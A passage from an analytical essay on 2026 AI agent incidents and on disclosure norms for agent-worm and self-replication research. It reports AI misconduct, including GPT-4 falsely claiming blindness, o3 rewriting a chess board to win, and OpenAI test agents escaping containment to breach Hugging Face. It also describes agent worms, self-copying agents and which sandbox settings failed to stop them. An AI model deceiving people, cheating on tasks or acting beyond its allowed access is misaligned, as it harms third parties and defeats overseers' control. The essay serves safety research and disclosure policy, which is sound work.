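Summerfield and colleagues argued for experiments of this kind in July 2025, a year before the incidents. They made four criticisms of research on "scheming", which means covertly pursuing goals that a model's makers would not want.

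Summerfield and colleagues thought researchers relied too much on anecdotes. In a famous one, GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit and falsely claimed to be blind to get past a test meant to block bots. People who repeat it often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. Summerfield and colleagues also found that many studies lacked suitable control conditions. In one, researchers told models to underperform on dangerous questions, and the models did. The result could reflect a tendency to hide abilities or a tendency to follow instructions.

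Their third complaint was that nobody had defined what would count as scheming. A model given conflicting orders to finish its work and to shut down may waver between them. It might waver in the same way if it were told to recommend one dessert and given information that another was better, and nobody would find that alarming. Lastly, they objected to describing results in terms of what models want or pretend. One paper used "pretending" or a related form 137 times, although a model can play many roles and may have no settled identity from which to pretend.

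Researchers who run such scenarios can reasonably reply to the complaint about anecdotes that they are only showing a behaviour is possible. Summerfield and colleagues quote a version of this reply from a study in which a model traded on inside information and then lied about it. The researchers wrote that they were offering an "existence proof" and drew no conclusion about how likely the behaviour was. The problem arises when other people cite the study as evidence that models tend to behave this way.

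Another reply is that a company cannot wait for a dangerous tendency to appear naturally before testing for it, so researchers have to create situations that might provoke it. Anthropic's experience partly supports this. Its checks before release gave no warning of the incidents, and it had never run a test that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. A contrived scenario of that type might have revealed the problem earlier, although it would still have needed controls to show which of its artificial features caused the behavior.

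The strongest reply is that in 2026 models did harmful things without anyone writing a story to encourage them. In OpenAI's training runs in May, some tasks were impossible only because an agent could not reach the files it needed. But these events are poor evidence of scheming in the full sense. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task in its four cases, and OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face attack to agents trying to solve their exercises. Recklessness in pursuit of a task explains both without a secret plan. Summerfield and colleagues, who had never said that models were harmless, had recommended trying such simpler explanations first.

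The reaction to Moltbook shows how easily people still make the mistakes of the ape researchers. On this social network for AI agents, which opened in early 2026, some posts seemed to show agents plotting against humans, and screenshots of them spread widely. People were behind some of the apparent plotting, since they could write posts themselves or tell their agents what to say. By contrast, investigators had the records of the runs that produced the notes OpenAI's agents exchanged in May and July. Those notes were also much less dramatic, and the first was a request for a missing file.

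### Which demonstrations came closest

Every earlier demonstration differed from the Hugging Face attack in who caused the harm, why it happened, or what was attacked.

| Demonstration | Danger it pointed to | Nearest event in 2026 | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosGPT | A user orders an agent to destroy humanity | People directing agents in ordinary cyberattacks | People do give harmful orders, but with more ordinary aims |
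| Morris II and AgentWorm | An attacker's message spreads from agent to agent | OpenAI's agents passing on notes about break-ins | Similar channel, but no outside attacker |
| PromptLock | A criminal has a model carry out extortion | The ransomware attack that Sysdig reported in July | Right actor and cause |
| Palisade and Toronto | Someone orders an agent to copy itself across weak machines | The attacks described by the NCSC | Right about known weaknesses, but the NCSC's finding is not about self-copying |
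| Chess experiments | A model cheats when it cannot win fairly | The Hugging Face attack | Right cause, harmless target |

PromptLock looks like the best forecast on this list, but it was barely a forecast, because someone was already using Claude for extortion in the summer that ESET found the prototype. The Toronto study was more useful to defenders, because the NCSC later found that real attackers' agents were exploiting familiar weaknesses, as the Toronto worm had.

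The chess experiments deserve more credit than they usually get. Researchers had models play against a much stronger chess program, and some of the models altered the record of the board instead of playing on, especially when told that they could not win by normal play. Summerfield and colleagues criticised the study because it also counted unexpected moves as hacking, but they accepted the main result for OpenAI's model o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. An agent that breaks into a website to find the answers to an exercise is cheating in the same way, with worse consequences.

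Measurements of ability were also accurate. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that several independent benchmarks had already shown that leading models could find unknown flaws and take over realistic networks, but had not measured whether the models would choose to do so. It also recalls a warning from the UK AI Security Institute, which had unintentionally given a model an impossible security exercise. The model tried to get into the system running the test.

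Almost everyone was wrong about who would cause an incident. The published attack prototypes were designed around a criminal or a careless user, but a well-meaning company caused the break-in at Hugging Face while running a routine test. The closest precedent is the Xerox PARC worm accident, which nobody had intended as a demonstration.

### What a record of agent attacks would need

The WildList accepted a virus only if someone had sent in a sample from a real incident. No equally strict record exists for agents, and the existing records measure different things.

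The OECD's incident monitor publishes summaries written by AI. *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (OECD, 2026) lists the cloud company Modal among the breached firms. But according to OpenAI's report, agents got into an application that a Modal customer was running, and Modal confirmed that its own platform was not compromised.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents* is more selective. It leaves out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, so demonstrations don't inflate the count. But of its 24 incidents from public sources, 21 come from Anthropic's descriptions of its own models and three from OpenAI. That split probably reflects which company publishes such details more than whose models misbehave. Bontchev had found a similar reporting bias in the WildList. According to the record, public accounts also often contain too little information to grade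 an incident with confidence.

A better record would keep four groups apart: demonstrations, accidents during tests, unrequested behaviour in ordinary use, and attacks that people ordered. For each case it would need:

- the agent's instructions, tools and permissions, because without them nobody can separate propensity from obedience;
- the model, and which of its safeguards were switched off;
- the dates on which the event happened, someone discovered it, the victim heard, and the public heard;
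- confirmation from a second party, such as the victim or an outside reviewer who has read the logs;
- the number of comparable runs in which nothing went wrong;
- later corrections, such as Anthropic's change of mind between July and September.

Some of this is already possible. OpenAI and Hugging Face confirmed that they were investigating the same attack partly by comparing stolen credentials, and Anthropic released the transcript of the PyPI incident so that others could check its analysis. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that the chief executive also asked for details of the attack on his company to be available for study. If a full transcript would help attackers, an outside reviewer could read it privately and publish only the facts on the list.

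Attacks by criminals will be harder to record. A company can search the logs of its own models, as Anthropic did, but nobody keeps such logs for an open-weight model on a criminal's computer. Investigators would have to work from the traces the agent left on the victim's network. They may be able to identify the framework, and sometimes the model, but they will seldom recover the instructions. The instructions should then be recorded as unknown, and nobody should use the case as evidence of what a model does unprompted.

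## Which publication norms fit agent demonstrations

From 1980 to 2026, the accidents came from programs running on networks that other people were using. The clearest cases of reuse happened after authors released working code.

| Demonstration | What the author built | Where it ran | Who heard first | What the author released | What the author claimed | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
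| Xerox PARC worm, by 1980 | Worm with an emergency stop | Xerox's own network | Not recorded | Description without listings | Such programs are hard to control | About 100 machines crashed, and the stop worked |
| Cohen's viruses, 1983–84 | Virus that did no damage | Shared university computer, then a dedicated one | Administrators | Timings, later outlines | A virus can take over a shared system within an hour | No reported damage, further tests banned |
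| Internet worm, 1988 | Worm with no payload and no stop | Open Internet | Nobody | The running worm | Nothing | Probably low thousands of machines infected |
| Ludwig's Stealth, 1991 | Working virus | Not recorded | Readers of his book | Source code | None on record | A published version spread widely |
| SATAN, 1995 | Scanner that did not break in | Networks its users chose | Selected experts and sites | Program and documentation | Intruders already had better tools | Administrators valued it, nobody counted break-ins |
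| Litchfield's exploit, 2002 | Exploit for one server program | A client's servers, at its request | Microsoft | Working exploit, after the patch | Unpatched servers could feed a worm | Slammer's author used it as a template |
| Fast-worm paper, 2002 | Mathematical model and simulator | Simulation only | Not recorded | Paper | A worm could reach nearly every target in 15 minutes | Slammer reached most of its targets in ten |
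| ChaosGPT, 2023 | Agent told to destroy humanity | Live Internet | Nobody | Videos and tweets | It would "Destroy Humanity" | No reported damage |
| Morris II, 2024 | Self-copying e-mail | Purpose-built test system | Model developers | Paper, some code, a defence | AI assistants can spread a worm | Misleading comparisons with 1988 |
| PromptLock, 2025 | Ransomware prototype | Isolated machines | Nobody | Paper, and an unlabelled upload | A model can run a whole attack | A security company mistook it for a new threat |
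| AgentWorm, 2026 | Worm for OpenClaw agents | Isolated network | OpenClaw's developers | Paper and a minimal version | 63% of attacks succeeded | Too early to tell |
| Palisade's agents, 2026 | Instructions for self-copying | Closed network, then four rented machines | Nobody, as far as the paper says | Paper, code and records | Self-replication is "no longer hypothetical" | No criminal reuse reported by December |
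| Toronto worm, 2026 | Worm on an open-weight model | Isolated network | Canadian authorities | Paper and detection signs, no code | Such threats are "no longer theoretical" | No independent repeat by December |

The most recent outcomes could still change. Slammer appeared more than five months after Litchfield publicly demonstrated his exploit, and Palisade's code had been online for only seven months by December 2026.

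### What carries over from malware

Information about dangerous programs still doesn't stay secret for long. In 1988, the number of reconstructed versions of the Internet worm known to Spafford more than doubled in eleven days. In April 2026, Anthropic tried to keep Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at breaking into software, away from attackers by giving it only to selected organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reported that a company blog post about the model's risks had leaked early through human error and a misconfigured publishing system.

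Rival developers threaten this kind of secrecy more than leaks do, because they can train a similar model without stealing anything. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) reports that by late June the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies believed nobody could confine such abilities to benign users any longer.

Containment can also fail because people realise too late what is happening. This happened with Shoch and Hupp's worm and with OpenAI's agents, even though their creators could stop them.

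A memorable name still shapes the coverage. Reporters compared Morris II with the 1988 worm, although Morris II had never left a test system. ESET named PromptLock before it knew the malware came from a university. Authors who choose a plain description will have a smaller audience but will mislead fewer people.

### Where the comparison breaks down

AI researchers borrowed many of their arguments about publication from computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe trace this to February 2019, when OpenAI announced the text generator GPT-2 but held back the larger versions, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. OpenAI called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure".

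Critics of OpenAI's delayed release of GPT-2 also drew on computer security norms. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, and argued that attackers could easily build their own and that defenders needed one to study. Two master's students at Brown University reproduced GPT-2 to show that holding it back was futile. One of them compared OpenAI's delay of several months with the month or so that researchers commonly wait before disclosing a software flaw.

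Shevlane and Dafoe accept that such arguments often work for software, where a patch may take only weeks and removes the flaw completely.

Their counterexample is a method for deriving a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, which a computer security researcher published in 2003. He acknowledged that the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which meant changing locks by hand all over the world. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. He had followed the customs of computer security, where publication usually leads to quick repairs, but locks cannot be repaired quickly.

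Self-copying agents are more like the locks, because no single patch would stop the Toronto worm and nobody can withdraw the open-weight model it ran on.

Written warnings have also become more useful to attackers. According to *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, the Toronto worm can exploit a flaw within hours of its publication, although the researchers supplied the information in the tests.

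AI agents probably shift Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", the group that gains most from a publication. The zone now extends to less skilled attackers, who could never have turned an advisory into an attack themselves but can give it to an agent. It also shrinks among more capable attackers, because those whose agents find flaws on their own have less need of published papers.

Defenders can use agents too. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that users, mostly companies repairing their own code, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7. A warning that an attacker's agent can act on within hours may therefore also lead to faster repairs, at least where the code's owner has such an agent and can install the patches.

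### Permission for every machine, and a tested stop

Authors should have permission for every machine their program accesses, and should test a way to stop it before they run it. The Internet worm is the obvious argument for both precautions. Morris did not ask anyone for permission, and once the worm was spreading he could only ask a friend to post instructions for removing it.

OpenAI's tests show that researchers can break these norms without intending to. The company ran its agents on its own machines and could switch them off, yet they reached Hugging Face. An escaped agent might reach any machine on the Internet, so researchers could not practically get permission from every owner in advance. A workable rule would require barriers that the agent cannot alter, like those around the Toronto worm's virtual machines, and one named person with the authority to halt the test.

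That person also needs practice. In June, OpenAI's responders let a suspicious test continue. A rehearsal with a staged escape might have taught them to stop the test before investigating.

Academic rules on permission are looser. The 2026 guidelines for the USENIX Security Symposium, a leading computer security conference, allow experiments on live services without consent. USENIX expects researchers to analyse the possible harm to the service and its users, consider other methods, and reduce the scale. They cannot justify a test merely by citing a similar earlier one.

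This exception is reasonable for measuring a website, because the researchers decide how many requests to send. The author of a self-copying program doesn't control its scale in the same way, so the exception should not cover such programs.

### Early notice, with a deadline

Advance notice can help even when there is no vendor to produce a patch. Early copies of SATAN gave CERT time to publish advice for administrators before the release. Because the release date was fixed, nobody could delay the tool indefinitely by asking for more time.

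The Toronto worm is a harder case because the Canadian authorities who heard about it first could not repair the machines such a worm might attack. An author in this position first has to work out who can help, and the existing channels make that difficult.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Even experienced researchers had trouble finding where to send a report. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Recipients did not normally pass reports on to other affected groups, so someone who found a flaw in many companies' models had to tell each company separately.

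Longpre and colleagues built a form with six required fields that people can use to send one report to several developers, coordinators and incident databases. They consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They define a flaw as conditions or behaviour that allow someone to violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, so the form covers more than software bugs. An agent that copies itself on request could qualify even if every program involved is working as designed. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) had earlier made a similar proposal to extend coordinated disclosure to flaws in machine-learning models.

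A shared form makes it easier to reach the right people, but the author still has to decide how long to give them before publishing. USENIX expects researchers to report vulnerabilities immediately, and may reject a paper if they delayed without a convincing reason. Where no patch is possible, the deadline could depend on how long security companies need to write and test detection rules. That is likely to take weeks, so the 90 days vendors often get for a patch would be too long.

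### Defences before code

Zhang and colleagues tested OpenClaw's security settings against AgentWorm, and the results show why defensive findings should be published early. Only the sandbox stopped the worm from spreading. Restricting the commands an agent could run blocked the worm's payload every time, but agents still stored the worm in 75% of trials and passed it on in 70%.

An operator who knew about the attack but not about these tests could easily have chosen the wrong setting. The comparison is very useful to that operator but gives an attacker little information. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend this kind of selective release, in which researchers put extra work into defensive tools and advice and publish those more freely than the rest of their work.

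Publishing detection methods requires more care. Grover's developers found that their detector could recognise much of the fake news Grover wrote. When they used it to filter out those articles, the rest were harder to detect unless the detector had many of them to train on. Anyone with a copy of the detector could filter their own output the same way, which Shevlane and Dafoe consider a reason not to make such detectors freely available.

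Criminals can avoid leaving the signs that the Toronto team published, but the list is still useful for catching careless imitators. Authors should not assume that publishing such a list makes it safe to release attack code.

### Vetted access with a review date

Zha and Wang withheld the details of their agent worm until fixes were available or an agreed date arrived. The Toronto team promises in its questions and answers to give qualified researchers access to its worm for defensive work, but gives no date for reconsidering who can have it.

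A temporary restriction on access can become a privilege for those who have it if nobody reviews the restriction. Anti-virus companies exchanged virus samples with each other for years, while independent testers struggled to get any. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) suggests that AI companies' access programmes may have similar problems. It reports that researchers had a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees helped them get access, and that people without connections sometimes received no answer. These observations come from informal discussions among researchers, so they show a concern in the field but not how common favouritism is.

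A review also needs to measure how close publicly available tools come to matching the withheld worm. The Toronto team has promised an open test network, and every six months outsiders could use a closed copy of it to test the best new open-weight models with ordinary agent software. Once one of these models can do roughly what the worm did, keeping the worm's code secret protects hardly anyone. If the models still fall far short, the team has a good reason to keep its restrictions for another six months.

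### Labelled samples

PromptLock is the best argument for labelling, since a verifiable university name would probably have prevented the confusion over who made it. Labels take little effort to add and don't require an author to reveal anything about an attack.

Labels do nothing to prevent misuse. Utku Sen labelled Hidden Tear as educational, and criminals adapted it anyway. A label should therefore help defenders identify a sample, and nobody should treat it as permission to publish the sample.

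Agents also make identification harder, because a file's fingerprint no longer matches once the program rewrites the file. Authors could instead register the parts that stay the same, such as the instructions that every machine in Palisade's chain received. A match would show where the text came from, but not who was using it.

### Reports that include instructions and failures

Palisade published the instructions it gave the agents, so readers could check how much the agents had done unprompted. It also published the number of runs in which each model refused, since withholding those numbers would have protected nobody.

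This norm conflicts with the previous ones when the instructions are the attack. A message that makes one agent infect another is both the experimental material and a working attack that others could reuse. Researchers can still publish what the agent's legitimate operator told it to do, which tools it had, and which defences they had switched off. They can describe the attacker's message in general terms and withhold its wording.

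Numbers of trials are rarely dangerous, and Zha and Wang could have published theirs while still withholding the names of the affected products.

Reviewers can check some material that is withheld from the public. USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) for its 2027 symposium lets authors keep code and data private if releasing them could help attackers. Authors must explain the omission, and USENIX asks them to show reviewers the material in confidence if at all possible. This would suit many agent demonstrations, although review by a few people working to a deadline is no substitute for a full attempt to repeat the experiment.

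### Outside checks and Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations so that they could repair important software before other people had similar models.

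Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who had earlier worked on safety at OpenAI, objected that Anthropic had given no comparison with existing security tools and no false alarm rate. She thought refusing even a limited release for independent evaluation served the company's image while preventing outside experts from checking its claims. Another commentator quoted alongside her thought the claims looked substantial.

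Some outsiders did get to test the model. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model was a step up from earlier ones, with a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. The evaluation is good evidence of ability, but it didn't provide the false-alarm rate that Khlaaf wanted for real software.

Anthropic published one on 22 May, more than six weeks after the announcement. Six independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had examined 1,752 reported flaws in open-source software that the model had rated high or critical in severity. They found that 90.6% were real, but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical. Overrated severity was therefore about three times as common as a report of a flaw that didn't exist.

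Some critics also misused numbers. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, and 75 of them, about 14%, had been patched with most of the 90-day period remaining. flyingpenguin (2026) instead compared the 75 fixes with 23,019 vulnerabilities, the model's estimate for all the open-source projects it had scanned, which included many flaws that nobody had yet checked.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026) did more to settle the argument because it treated finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills. It combined about 15 benchmarks, most of them measuring exploitation, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Some people who thought the model was no better than GPT-5.5 had been looking at results from an early version.

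The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. In May, 21 large organisations published 262% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the increase might only reflect more searching. In curl, a widely used program already checked with several AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's main advantages in finding flaws were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered.

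Much of the evidence in Epoch AI's independent review was not independent of Anthropic. The review attributed much of the jump in exploitation to four sets of tests. Anthropic had created one and, by its own account, supported the development of two others, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. The UK institute ran the fourth. Anthropic's involvement doesn't make the scores wrong, but it would be useful to know how far ahead the model looks without the three sets Anthropic made or supported.

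In May, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that early fears about the model seemed exaggerated. Six weeks of restricted use could not show that, because the people most likely to misuse the model didn't have it. In November, Britain's cyber agency reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks, but these involved other models and resold access, so they don't show whether the fears were exaggerated either.

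Releasing a model publicly doesn't guarantee that others can test it properly. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several organisations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, because it refused some test prompts or passed them to a weaker model. Such a test fairly measures what the public can do with the product, but not what someone could do after getting past the safeguards.

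For a claim as serious as Anthropic's, a few evaluators chosen by someone other than the company should have access to the model without its safeguards. They should be free to publish unfavourable results, with only the details of unfixed flaws removed.

### What conferences can enforce

Conferences have some power over researchers because academics need to publish. For its 2026 symposium, USENIX required every paper to include an ethics appendix. Authors had to identify the people their work might affect, and justify both doing the research and publishing it. Approval from a university ethics board was not enough, because such boards may not understand computer security. In its guidelines, USENIX accepted that the most ethical choice is sometimes not to publish. It also called it unethical to foresee harm, go ahead anyway, and then explain how others could avoid that harm.

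USENIX has since relaxed the rule, and the appendix is only "strongly encouraged" for 2027, although reviewers will still consider ethics and can reject a paper over it. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues report in *Reflection, Education, Consistency* that the mandatory version caught many authors off guard. In its first round, for the 2025 symposium, USENIX rejected more than 20% of papers, mainly because they lacked an ethics section. The rejection rate therefore doesn't indicate how many authors had done something unethical. Several of the 20 researchers Hantke and colleagues interviewed feared that stricter rules would encourage box-ticking, with authors asking language models to write the section.

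USENIX could keep the lighter rule for routine papers and still require the appendix for any program that copies itself or attacks systems without supervision. Few papers involve such programs, and containment is a real concern in all of them.

Review at this stage, however, comes after the program has run, and USENIX allows authors to post their papers during review. Hantke and colleagues discuss earlier proposals to have researchers register a study before they begin. Registration would let a reviewer ask about an emergency stop while there is still time to add one. It would not reach people who never submit to a conference, such as the maker of ChaosGPT.

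### Three objections

By following the seven norms, careful people can prevent some accidents and give attackers less to reuse, even though a criminal building an AI worm will ignore all seven. Cohen argued in 1984 that bans stop only trustworthy people, but well-meaning people caused the accidents at PARC and Hugging Face and wrote the code that criminals reused in Slammer and Mebroot.

The Brown students' copy of GPT-2 supports a stronger version of the objection, that withholding something may seem pointless if two students can rebuild it. Shevlane and Dafoe's reply, that many attackers are less capable than the best ones, will become weaker as agents get better at rebuilding published work. That is a good reason to set an end date for secrecy, but it doesn't affect the norms on permission, labels or honest reporting, because they don't depend on secrecy.

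The second objection is that norms favour large laboratories. Project Glasswing did, since its launch partners included several of the world's biggest technology companies. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this "differential access". Independent researchers usually have to use ordinary accounts, and in 2024 the leading AI companies' terms prohibited research into most sensitive flaws. Companies had already suspended some researchers' accounts without warning.

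Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections:

- a legal safe harbour, in which a company promises not to take legal action against good-faith researchers who follow its disclosure policy;
- a technical safe harbour, which protects their accounts from suspension, either because a university or nonprofit has approved them in advance or because the company offers a transparent appeal.

Safe harbours would help people who study agents built on commercial models, since a self-copying test can look just like misuse to the company running the model. They would also address Granick's old worry that vendors use legal threats to hide poor products. But a company can make promises only about its own services. If a researcher's agent breaks into somebody else's computer, the safe harbour doesn't authorize the break-in or compensate the computer's owner.

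Following the norms would still take a larger share of a small team's budget than of Anthropic's. Shared resources could reduce the difference. A public test network would save each team from building its own, and a coordinator could handle reports for people who have never dealt with a vendor.

Finally, waiting to publish may slow down defence, but Project Glasswing suggests that publishing sooner does not always speed it up. Anthropic found flaws faster than volunteer maintainers could deal with them, and some maintainers asked it to slow its reports because they needed more time to design patches. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Publishing the details immediately would have put more pressure on those maintainers and exposed their users until patches were ready.

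Waiting does cause harm when users could already protect themselves. OpenClaw's sandbox existed before Zhang and colleagues tested it, so its users only needed to be told to switch it on. Authors can publish such advice at once and withhold the attack's details until the deadline. Some attackers will learn from the advice that a weakness exists, but they will still have to find it, while users can change the setting the same day.
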